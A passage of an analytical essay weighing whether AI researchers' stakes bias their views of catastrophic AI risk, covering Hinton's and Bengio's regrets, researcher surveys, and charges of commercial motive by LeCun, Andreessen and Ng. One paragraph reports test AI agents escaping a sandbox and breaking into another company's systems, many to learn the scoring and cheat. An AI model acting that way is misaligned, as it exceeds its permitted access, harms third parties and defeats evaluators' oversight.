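Hinton now thinks he was also wrong about brains. He told the journalist Ben Lazarus in the Spectator that for "49 of the 50 years" he worked on neural networks, he believed brains were better and the networks were feeble imitations. Two observations changed his mind. The first was that AI systems already beat people at some tasks, even though ChatGPT had roughly one trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion. The second, which Bengio took up from Hinton's May 2023 talk, was that computers share what they learn far faster than people do.

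This second mistake doesn't quite match what he said in 2015, when he compared people to the child and AI to the parents. He could evidently imagine machines more intelligent than people then, though he later said he had still thought brains were superior. Perhaps he meant that brains were better than any network he expected to see built soon. He told the New Statesman that he had always thought AI would catch up with the brain and was surprised only by how quickly AI might overtake it.

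Hinton does not say in any of these statements that he thought the danger was distant because he wanted it to be. When Zhao asked him directly about regret, in a conversation that lasted about an hour, he talked about what he had known, what he had expected and how many other people had been working on the same ideas. He has given many interviews and may have said more in another one, but these statements don't justify attributing Bengio's self-diagnosis to him.

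Some of Hinton's remarks come close to describing motivated reasoning. In June 2023 he told the New Statesman that he believed his own warnings intellectually but not emotionally. When the interviewer asked what was stopping him, he said, "Well, it's too awful." He was saying that the horror of a conclusion kept part of him from accepting it. But he was describing his feelings in 2023, after he had accepted the conclusion intellectually and begun to warn people. Hinton went public despite this gap between belief and feeling, whereas Bengio, who had a similar gap when he read Russell's book, changed nothing at the time.

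Hinton usually attributes his earlier lack of worry to inattention. He says people don't think about a problem until it is close, and care most about what will happen in their children's lifetime. He explains his colleagues' attitude the same way. Fortune reports him saying that where AI will finally lead is not "top of mind" for researchers and technology companies. People can be inattentive because they would rather not look, as Bengio said of himself, or because they are busy, and Hinton has not said that he was avoiding anything.

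Hinton also has a weaker case than Bengio for blaming the indifference of nearly everyone around him, if he is right about his own character. In the Nobel Prize interview he said that his atheist parents sent him to a Christian school, where he decided at a young age that everyone around him was wrong. That helped him persist with neural networks when nearly all computer scientists thought they were nonsense, and he says he is "very good at ignoring what other people say".

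The sweetness of discovery certainly motivated Hinton, but he gave it as his reason for doing the research, not for believing anything. The two can be connected, because someone who loves his work has a motive to think it harmless. His 2015 remarks count against that explanation for his views on control, since he already held the unwelcome view. It could still explain his views on timing. He had spent his life trying to understand the brain by imitating it and may have been inclined to think it hard to match, but this is speculation, and he does not explain his views this way himself.

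### "Somebody else would have"

Since 2023 Hinton has defended himself by saying that AI would have been developed without him, though he has stopped apologising for this defence. At first he called it an excuse and said that it consoled him. In December 2025 he told Zhao that without him AI might have come "a week or two" later, and that this was why he didn't feel very guilty. In January 2026 he told Newsnight simply that it would have been developed without him. The argument is no stronger now than when he called it an excuse, and it is still as comforting.

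Hinton may still be right that someone else would have done the work without him. Khatchadourian writes that deep learning took off from about 2010 because large collections of data and cheap video-game processors became available, without any profound theoretical breakthrough. Once those existed, someone was likely to try large neural networks and find that they worked. Hinton also points out that journalists like to credit one person with what many people did. He considers this nearly always nonsense in science, including in his own case, though he makes exceptions for Newton and Einstein.

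A delay of a week or two still seems too short. In the same interview Hinton says that 20 or 40 years ago perhaps a hundred people were working on ideas like his, so each had a reasonable chance of finding something important. Removing one of those hundred should matter far more than removing one of the hundreds of thousands who work on AI today. The field was also deeply unpopular. When Hinton brought his 1986 paper to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Minsky left the room without reading it, according to the New Statesman. Bengio has recalled that scientists almost abandoned neural networks. If hardly anyone else was willing to persist, someone who did so for 40 years was not so easy to replace. The delay can't be measured, but months or years are at least as plausible as weeks.

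If Hinton is right about the delay, his excuse shows that he made little difference to when AI arrived. It doesn't show that he was right to take part, since each of the other ninety-nine researchers could say the same, and together they did build it. The excuse also covers only his part in building AI. Other people could have made his discoveries, but few could have given a warning in 2015 with as much authority, because he had invented much of the technology and worked for the company that was investing most heavily in it. He did not hide his opinion, which appeared in the New Yorker, but he waited until 2023 to make it a public cause.

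A critic who finds Hinton's excuse feeble can learn something about his conscience, but the excuse has no bearing on whether the risk is real. A chemist who helped invent a pesticide could correctly say that a rival firm was about to invent it too, whether the pesticide later proved harmless or poisoned a river. By calling his argument an excuse, Hinton implied that there might be some harm to excuse, but evidence of that harm has to come from what AI systems can do and whether anyone can control them.

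### Hinton and Bengio compared

The two men made much the same error. Hinton by 2015 and Bengio by 2019 knew the argument that people might be unable to control advanced AI. Both thought such AI was far off, and both gave up that belief within a few months around the beginning of 2023. Their new estimates used the same range, 5 to 20 years, but Hinton was less confident in it. In the Nobel interview he gave a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in that time, a guess he had first made a year earlier, whereas Bengio gave a 90% chance for human-level AI.

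Bengio and Hinton differ most in what they say about their own bias. Bengio says he did not want to look in uncomfortable places. Hinton says he was wrong, inattentive and in love with discovery, but he does not say that he believed what he wished to believe. So only Bengio can be cited as a founder of the field who confessed to wishful thinking, and he hedged his confession.

Bengio and Hinton both wish they had understood the risks sooner, but journalists have exaggerated how much either man regrets. Bengio disowned the BBC's headline and, when asked about regret in 2026, admitted only that he had been slow. Hinton has talked about regret far more often and more openly, and he is willing to call himself sad, but he has said at least four times since October 2024 that he would do the same again.

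On responsibility, Hinton argues that his part in the outcome was small, because AI would have arrived at nearly the same time without him. Bengio focuses on what he failed to notice and on what it would mean to have helped build something that kills everyone. He may be judging himself too harshly, since he was also one researcher among many and could make the same argument as Hinton. In 2015 Hinton could already describe the danger that Bengio says he himself was looking away from, so Hinton may be too easy on himself.

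## The case for discounting researchers who dismiss the risk

Many AI researchers, like Bengio, would like to think well of their life's work. If that wish helped keep him from taking catastrophic risk seriously, it may be doing the same to colleagues who dismiss the risk today. Some people conclude that outsiders should give those colleagues' assurances less weight.

### The argument from Bengio's case

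The careers, money and self-respect of people who build AI depend on AI being good for the world. One of the most eminent of them says he didn't want to look in uncomfortable places. Other researchers have the same things to lose, and psychologists have found the tendency he describes in ordinary people, so it probably affects many of his colleagues. A researcher with such a stake might well dismiss the risk even if it were real, so his dismissal is weaker evidence for an outsider than his expertise would suggest.

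Bengio's example supports this argument better than a company executive's would. Fortune (2023) noted that he was the only one of the three Turing laureates who had not taken a job with a technology giant. He had also supervised a student who feared loss of control, and he had read Russell's book. If he could still ignore the risk, so could a researcher who owns shares in an AI company and has never read the arguments.

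The argument also weakens any appeal to the number of experts who agree. If a thousand experts all want the same answer, they may all stop checking at the same point. The thousandth opinion would then add little to the first, and outsiders could not safely assume, as they usually do, that one of the experts would have noticed a mistake.

Generalizing from Bengio to other researchers is harder to defend. He named several causes of his neglect and did not say how much his wish for the field to do good contributed. The same pressure also affects people differently. Hinton worked at Google in 2015 and loved his research, but still gave a bleak answer about controlling AI. Russell had written a leading AI textbook and presumably wanted the field to do good as much as anyone, yet he warned about the risk. The pressure might still shift the average opinion of a large group, but Bengio's account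 of himself can't establish that.

### Turing and Russell

Accusations of wishful thinking about AI are much older than the confessions. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing considered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He called one the "heads in the sand" objection: the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that they can't. Turing said that people seldom put this so openly but it affects most of those who think about the subject, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He thought intellectuals were especially prone to it because they value thinking so highly. Instead of refuting the objection, he suggested consolation.

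Seventy-three years later, Hinton gave almost the same reason, "it's too awful", for not feeling the force of his own warnings. But Turing's diagnosis fits AI researchers only loosely, because he was describing people who would prefer that machines not think, while AI researchers want machines to think and need the result to be harmless.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell collected AI researchers' quick replies to the problem of control and treated them as a kind of denial. One reply was that pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He was struck by a 2016 report in which leading researchers called superhuman robots probably impossible, after their field had spent decades defending the possibility against philosophers. He compared this to cancer biologists announcing that there would never be a cure. He suspected that the researchers were uniting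 to defend AI against what they saw as an attack. Group loyalty of this kind can produce motivated reasoning, as can the motive Bengio describes, a person's wish to feel good about his own work. Bengio read the book early, so he had probably seen Russell's explanation four years before he offered his own.

Khatchadourian had noticed the pattern by 2015, when he wrote that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in" AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Their stake in the field might explain why they dismissed the risk, but so might their knowledge of the technology. The people who built AI systems knew best that those systems could then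 barely guide a robot to open a door.

### Self-deception or greed

Bengio and Hinton both criticise today's AI companies, but they disagree about what is wrong with the people who run them.

Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that he had spoken with leaders across the major companies and that many of them shared his concerns. In Goldman's paraphrase, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay among the makers of the most capable systems if they are to do anything positive with AI. Competition pushes them to build ever more powerful systems and to see their own work as beneficial. Bengio used "motivated cognition" to describe this effect, not to accuse them of failing to see the danger.

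Hinton is harsher. In his Guardian interview, which HK01's *諾奬得主AI教父警告* dates to 3 November 2026, he said that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all "understand the risks" and don't care. Tom's Guide quotes him as saying, "They'd rather have the money," and he added that this was his belief.

Hinton claims that these men see the danger clearly and go ahead anyway, which is not motivated reasoning. He did much the same in 2015, though he gave the pleasure of discovery as his reason, not money. If he is right about them, an outsider should distrust what they do, and perhaps what they say in public, but would learn a lot from hearing what they privately think. If Bengio is right, their private thoughts are biased in the same way as their speeches, and hearing them would help much less.

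Hinton has also said that researchers and companies hardly think about where AI will end up, which would be inattention. In July 2025 he said that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly", which would be dishonest. Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ calls out tech giants for downplaying risks* (2025) reports that he made an exception for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who he thought really wanted to do something about the risk. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* he points out that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has a large financial interest in nobody slowing down. These descriptions could each be true of different people.

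Hinton and Bengio can only infer what executives think. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, had a closer view. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". That supports Hinton's view of what executives know. It doesn't show that they prefer money, since a frightened person may also sincerely believe that he is the right one to be in charge. HK01 reports that in September Altman said the world should trust his company to do the right thing, because it was the right thing and the company understood how much it mattered. This statement doesn't reveal his motive, since someone with the self-image Bengio describes would say it sincerely and someone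 who only wanted money would also say it.

The difference between lying and self-deception may not matter much to regulators. Hinton told the Guardian, according to Common Dreams, that letting AI companies regulate themselves is like letting tobacco companies design the warnings on their packets. That would be unwise even if the tobacco executives had talked themselves into believing that cigarettes were safe. But the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding how far to trust an expert's sincere opinion, and Hinton's charge is of little help with that decision.

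### What surveys of researchers show

If stakes distort judgement, people with larger stakes should dismiss the risk more often. Several surveys allow at least a rough comparison.

AI Impacts, which focuses on existential risk, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. The organisation's own paper on the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists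 gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The researchers also expected powerful AI sooner. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in 2024.

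Everyone in these samples publishes AI research, and so has something to lose if AI turns out to be a disaster. Yet about half of them put the chance of disaster at one in ten or higher. Their stakes may have affected their judgement, but did not make dismissal the normal view. Discounting dismissive researchers now means discounting a smaller part of the field than it did in 2015. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

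The surveys can't show whether researchers' stake in AI lowered their estimates, because that would require a comparison with people who know as much about AI but have no career in it. The audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 question and gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. The difference between that and the researchers' 16% may not reflect bias, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, they answered more than two years later, and their question had an added phrase about AI development going "unimpeded".

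AI Impacts also struggles to reach the people with the most money at stake. In the 2024 round it wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Its researchers think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. We also don't know how carefully the respondents thought about their answers. The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* she suggests that such surveys attract junior people and people who want to be heard. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, doubts in the same article that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis".

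*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a June and July 2024 survey by a team at University College London that distrusts probability questions altogether. The team instead asked people to say in their own words which one thing worried them most about AI. It invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 answers. Only 3% wrote about existential risk and another 4% about alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

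The 3% and the 10% can be reconciled. A researcher can put the chance of human extinction at one in ten when asked for a number and still worry more about fake news, particularly if he thinks extinction is decades off. Bengio was in a similar position in 2019, when he accepted that the danger was possible but still felt good about his work. The UCL result therefore shows how few researchers thought first of catastrophic risk in 2024, not how many dismissed it.

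O'Donovan and colleagues found that people in firms were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI, as the argument predicts. People in firms were also slightly more likely to be worried about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%). The team reports no such difference for existential risk, but so few people mentioned it that a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

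Views on training data are a clearer test of whether money influences researchers, because AI companies would save a great deal if they could use other people's text and images without asking. In the same survey, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need explicit permission from whoever created the material, a difference that was not statistically significant. The industry side was also only slightly more in favour of unrestricted use than the British public, 25% against 20%, which Tech Brew (2025) called perhaps unsurprising. If salaries strongly influenced researchers' opinions, the effect should have shown up here.

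The team found a much wider gap between researchers and the public. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of people in a British government survey. The gap comes largely from different views of the benefits. Over a third of the public could see no positive effect of AI on people's lives, against fewer than 1% of researchers, whereas both groups picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers' optimism could come from their stake in AI, but a person protecting his self-image would presumably find it at least as useful to play down the harms. People who see a lot of good in AI may simply be the ones who go to work on it.

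Both survey teams have faced accusations of poor sampling, mostly from each other. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from only about 4% of those they invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* uses the lower figure to argue that its own survey, which had a 15% response rate in 2023, was sounder. AI Impacts' rate fell to 10% in the next round. Neither team can say much about the large majority who never replied.

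Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to testing the argument directly, but on a tiny scale. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5. "AGI" in the statements means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for the six statements that bear most directly on dismissal:

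| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
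| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first row looks like what we would expect if the argument were right, with industry respondents the most dismissive and safety researchers the least. The rows on AIs as mere tools and on whether researchers should be concerned show the same order. But on the other three statements, industry respondents are less dismissive than academics, and they are the least likely of any group to call safety work a waste of time.

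The groups are also very small. Field gives their sizes only as percentages, but the averages match groups of seven safety researchers and fourteen people in industry. If one of those fourteen had answered "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree", the 0.30 gap between industry and academics in the first row would almost disappear. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large for one answer to erase. But most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship on which Field did the study, and people seldom go into AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous, so that gap probably reflects who chooses the work more than how the work changes their beliefs.

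Field instead favours the explanation that sceptics haven't read the literature. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gain power. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

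This explanation is a serious rival to the argument from stakes, because a person who has never come across an idea can't have rejected it for selfish reasons. But people also read more about things that already worry them, and they may avoid things that threaten them. Field tested whether reading changes minds by giving each person one of four short texts at random: three warnings, one of them by Russell, and an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reading a few pages is a weak test, but Bengio read all of Russell's book and didn't change his work, so ignorance can't have been the whole explanation in his case.

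Two of Field's figures fit Bengio's old state of mind rather well. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe but that its most discussed cause was not worth worrying about yet.

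None of these surveys gives the argument much support, but comparing employers may be the wrong test for Bengio's version of it. His motive was wanting to feel good about his work, and professors share that motive with engineers at OpenAI. If both groups were equally biased, a survey comparing them would show no difference.

### The insiders who warn

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". When Coxon resigned in September, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he works on AI alignment, publicly agreed. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

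A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, he wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, proposed a three-step plan, and committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did. Altman said he agreed.

These people have more money at stake in AI than almost any professor, yet some of them are among the most frightened people in the field. So the simple version of the argument, that a stake in AI makes people dismiss its dangers, is wrong about AI companies in 2026.

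The signatories may not be typical of their colleagues, because they selected themselves, and the 1,100 names are hard to interpret without knowing how many people declined to sign. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Sounding the alarm might also serve a company's interests.

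Defenders of the argument can reply that the comfortable belief has changed. Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only as long as they can make a respectable case for it. In 2018 a researcher could make such a case for the view that there was no danger. By 2026 this had become much harder inside a leading company, where people see the newest systems before anyone else. But someone who accepts the danger and wants to keep his job can still believe that AI is coming anyway and that it is better for his company to build it than for another to. This belief lets him feel good about his work, perhaps even heroic, without denying any of the risk.

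This closely resembles what Bengio told Goldman about the companies' wish to stay at the frontier. It also fits Coxon's comparison of his two employers. He said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake, while at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood" but the company was racing to get there first. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. He may well be right about his work, but he also needs to believe this in order to stay.

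The UCL survey gives weak evidence of the same pattern among researchers in general. About half agreed that AGI, which the team left undefined, is inevitable. They were more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The figures don't show that the same individuals held both views. Still, believing that a dangerous technology is inevitable makes it easier to work on, as Hinton found when he told himself that somebody else would have done it.

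A critic will object that this argument can be used against any opinion, because researchers who dismiss the danger and researchers who warn about it can both be accused of protecting their work. The argument would then give no reason to distrust any particular opinion.

The objection is right about people's general attitude to AI, but the argument still applies to particular claims. When an Anthropic employee says AI might kill everyone, her stake gives her little reason to want that to be true. When she says the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, she and her employer badly need to believe it, so a listener has more reason to check it. Irving disputes a claim of this kind. He thinks companies exaggerate how far their competitors trap them, and says they could stop on their own. Hinton told NDTV that companies say they want regulation but generally oppose any particular regulation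 somebody proposes.

The older and simpler belief that there is no danger may still be comfortable for people who can't cast themselves as the careful builder. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, so Huang would gain little from the idea that one laboratory must win. This is only a guess about Huang, but it suggests that outsiders need to work out what each speaker would like to be true before discounting what they say.

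### LeCun's reasons

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, still dismisses the risk entirely. Forlini (2026) interviewed him in early October for the Fortune article *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

LeCun has a stake too. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes the start-up as a bet on "world models", which LeCun pursues because he thinks large language models are a dead end. If language models went on to match human intelligence, AMI Labs would lose much of its reason to exist. But he founded the company because he already held this view. Field cites a post from 2023, when LeCun still worked for Meta, which was building its own language models. In it he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, and his conclusion has not changed since he left.

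His main reason is technical. Language models learn to predict the next word in a sequence, and he thinks this can't give them a real understanding of the physical world. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models were very limited and not a viable path to intelligence like ours, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His alternative, JEPA, is meant to build an internal picture of its surroundings and predict how they will change. If he is right, making language models larger will never produce a system that outwits humanity.

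*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports further reasons he gave in Seoul on 12 October. He said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, and that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. He also said that AI advances gradually, in many fields at different times, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet aircraft.

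In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing alarmed many people by getting out of an isolated environment, or sandbox, and breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for such cases. A tighter sandbox would presumably have stopped these agents, but it wouldn't have changed what they tried to do, which is what worries people who fear loss of control. SMARTmania, citing the independent investigation, says that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Nobody had told them to do that. LeCun's exception for software is also large, since an agent needs to understand software to break into other computers.

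LeCun's point about gradual progress is stronger. If AI improves step by step, small disasters should come before any large one, and people can learn from them. Hinton partly agrees. He told the Guardian that the Hugging Face attack was like the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that he expects something like Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps a huge power cut or a week without banking, which might make people pay attention. But warnings help only if companies and governments act on them. The comparison with jets depends on a similar condition, because aircraft are safe thanks to strict, enforced standards. Hinton wants a regulator that would make companies prove a model does more good than harm before they release it, as drug companies must. He and LeCun may disagree more about whether such standards exist for AI than about whether they would work.

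Even if the argument about language models is correct, it covers only language models. LeCun wants to build machines that understand the physical world and plan what to do in it, and he can't use the weaknesses of today's chatbots to show that those machines would be safe.

All these replies are about AI, not LeCun. Someone who dismisses him because he runs AMI Labs still won't know whether language models can learn how the physical world works, or whether they would have to learn this to be dangerous.

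## The case for discounting researchers who warn of it

LeCun thinks people who warn of catastrophe misunderstand language models, but he also questions their motives, as do several other prominent figures in the industry. They argue that people who warn have something to gain from being believed, such as favourable laws, research grants or a reputation for conscience. An outsider should therefore give their warnings less weight than their expertise would suggest.

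### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, set out the fullest version of this argument in June 2023, a week after Bengio and Hinton signed the statement on extinction. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023) borrows economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "bootleggers" in reform movements. The names come from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists supported because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society and bootleggers supported because they would make a fortune selling it illegally. Andreessen's AI Baptists sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of approved companies and kept out start-ups and open-source developers.

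On this account, the Baptists win public support for new rules, and the bootleggers shape those rules to suit themselves. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he says those banks are now much larger. He thinks the bootleggers benefit "even when the Baptists are right". A listener could therefore believe Bengio is sincere, and even correct, and still worry about who will gain from his warnings.

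Andreessen's argument up to this point is about regulation. A true warning can lead to a bad law, so the argument gives no reason to doubt the warning. He admits that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and promises to consider the Baptists' arguments on their merits. His main reply is that AI is not alive and so can't want to kill anyone. He then questions the Baptists' motives anyway, because he considers their position unusually extreme and unscientific. The essayist Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, complains that Andreessen calls them names instead of answering them. Jacobs isn't defending his own side, since he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

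Andreessen repeated the comparison on his firm's podcast that July, as Fortune (2023) reported. The firm has since re-issued another conversation from that summer, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary that still calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped start Google's deep-learning team, made a similar charge in October 2023. According to Business Insider, he told an Australian newspaper that the biggest technology companies hoped to use the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about strict regulation. OODA Loop quotes him as adding that some would "rather not have to try to compete with open source". That December he told a US Senate forum that large companies wanted rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also put the chance of AI causing human extinction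 within a century at about one in 10 million, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Someone who believes the odds are that low needs to explain why so many capable people say otherwise, and bad motives are one explanation.

Ng has hardly changed his position since. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes him saying in September 2026 that "this wave of PR has kicked up again". At a summit in New Delhi that autumn, he listed three business motives for alarm: it brings publicity, persuades investors that a company's technology must be powerful, and may persuade governments to block cheaper or free models. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) also reports a less familiar motive he mentioned, that a company whose product does damage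 would like to say "my rogue AI did it".

LeCun directs the charge mainly at Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules against open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture means that an industry's dominant companies shape its rules to suit themselves. On 22 November 2026, LeCun wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and that Amodei wanted to stay in control himself. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reproduces the post.

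### How well the commercial charge fits

The critics disagree about whether alarm is good for business. Ng calls it great publicity, while LeCun calls it the worst marketing campaign imaginable, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). They may have different audiences in mind, since a claim that frightens customers could still impress investors. But if people in the industry can't agree on whether talk of extinction makes money, it is harder to be sure that executives talk about it for that reason.

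LeCun also wavers on whether Amodei believes his own warnings. In a 2025 post he said that someone who fears AI and keeps building it must be dishonest or morally corrupt, or else have a "huge superiority complex". The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that he also called Amodei "deluded" about the dangers. He repeated that word in October 2026, but the November post describes a deliberate scheme, which Amodei could carry out without believing in the danger. Kunda's theory would allow a mixture, in which someone who wants control easily comes to believe that nobody else can safely have it.

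If companies warn about AI for commercial gain, we would expect them to ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Some of the record fits this. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that increasingly powerful open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, could create serious risks because a developer can't control a model after releasing it. But he also said that the open-weights models of the time posed fairly limited risks, and in July 2026 he said that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

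Other people complain that Anthropic asks for too little. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Amodei's proposals are timid for someone who thinks extreme danger may be near, and that this makes his warnings easy to dismiss as an attempt to shape regulation in his favour. A company that wanted to crush small competitors would presumably ask for expensive rules, so Anthropic may instead be trying to avoid them. That motive is also selfish, but it would give the company a reason to play the danger down. Without the details of the bill, we also can't rule out that Anthropic could easily meet terms that a start-up could not.

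Companies also don't need the threat of extinction to get burdensome laws. The European Union's AI Act lists loss of control among the risks of powerful models, but it also lists cyberattacks, help with making weapons and major accidents. Ng himself accepts that AI creates real cybersecurity risks. A firm looking for a pretext could have cited these other risks and avoided the ridicule that warnings of extinction attract.

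Ng regards the warnings of September 2026, which began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, as a publicity campaign. But Constantin writes that her publication's reporting found people imitating one another, not coordinating. Within days of the resignation, technology workers were posting joke versions of it. Companies could still exploit a fear they didn't plan. Investors such as Steve Eisman suspect them of doing so, and critics said the same of the letter that more than 1,100 laboratory employees signed in July. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) adds the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could theoretically stop itself.

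Even where the charge of commercial motive is right, it applies only to companies and their shareholders. Bengio is still a professor, and Hinton has left Google and wants a regulator that could keep products off the market. A critic who wants to discount their warnings has to find more personal motives.

### Grants, guilt and importance

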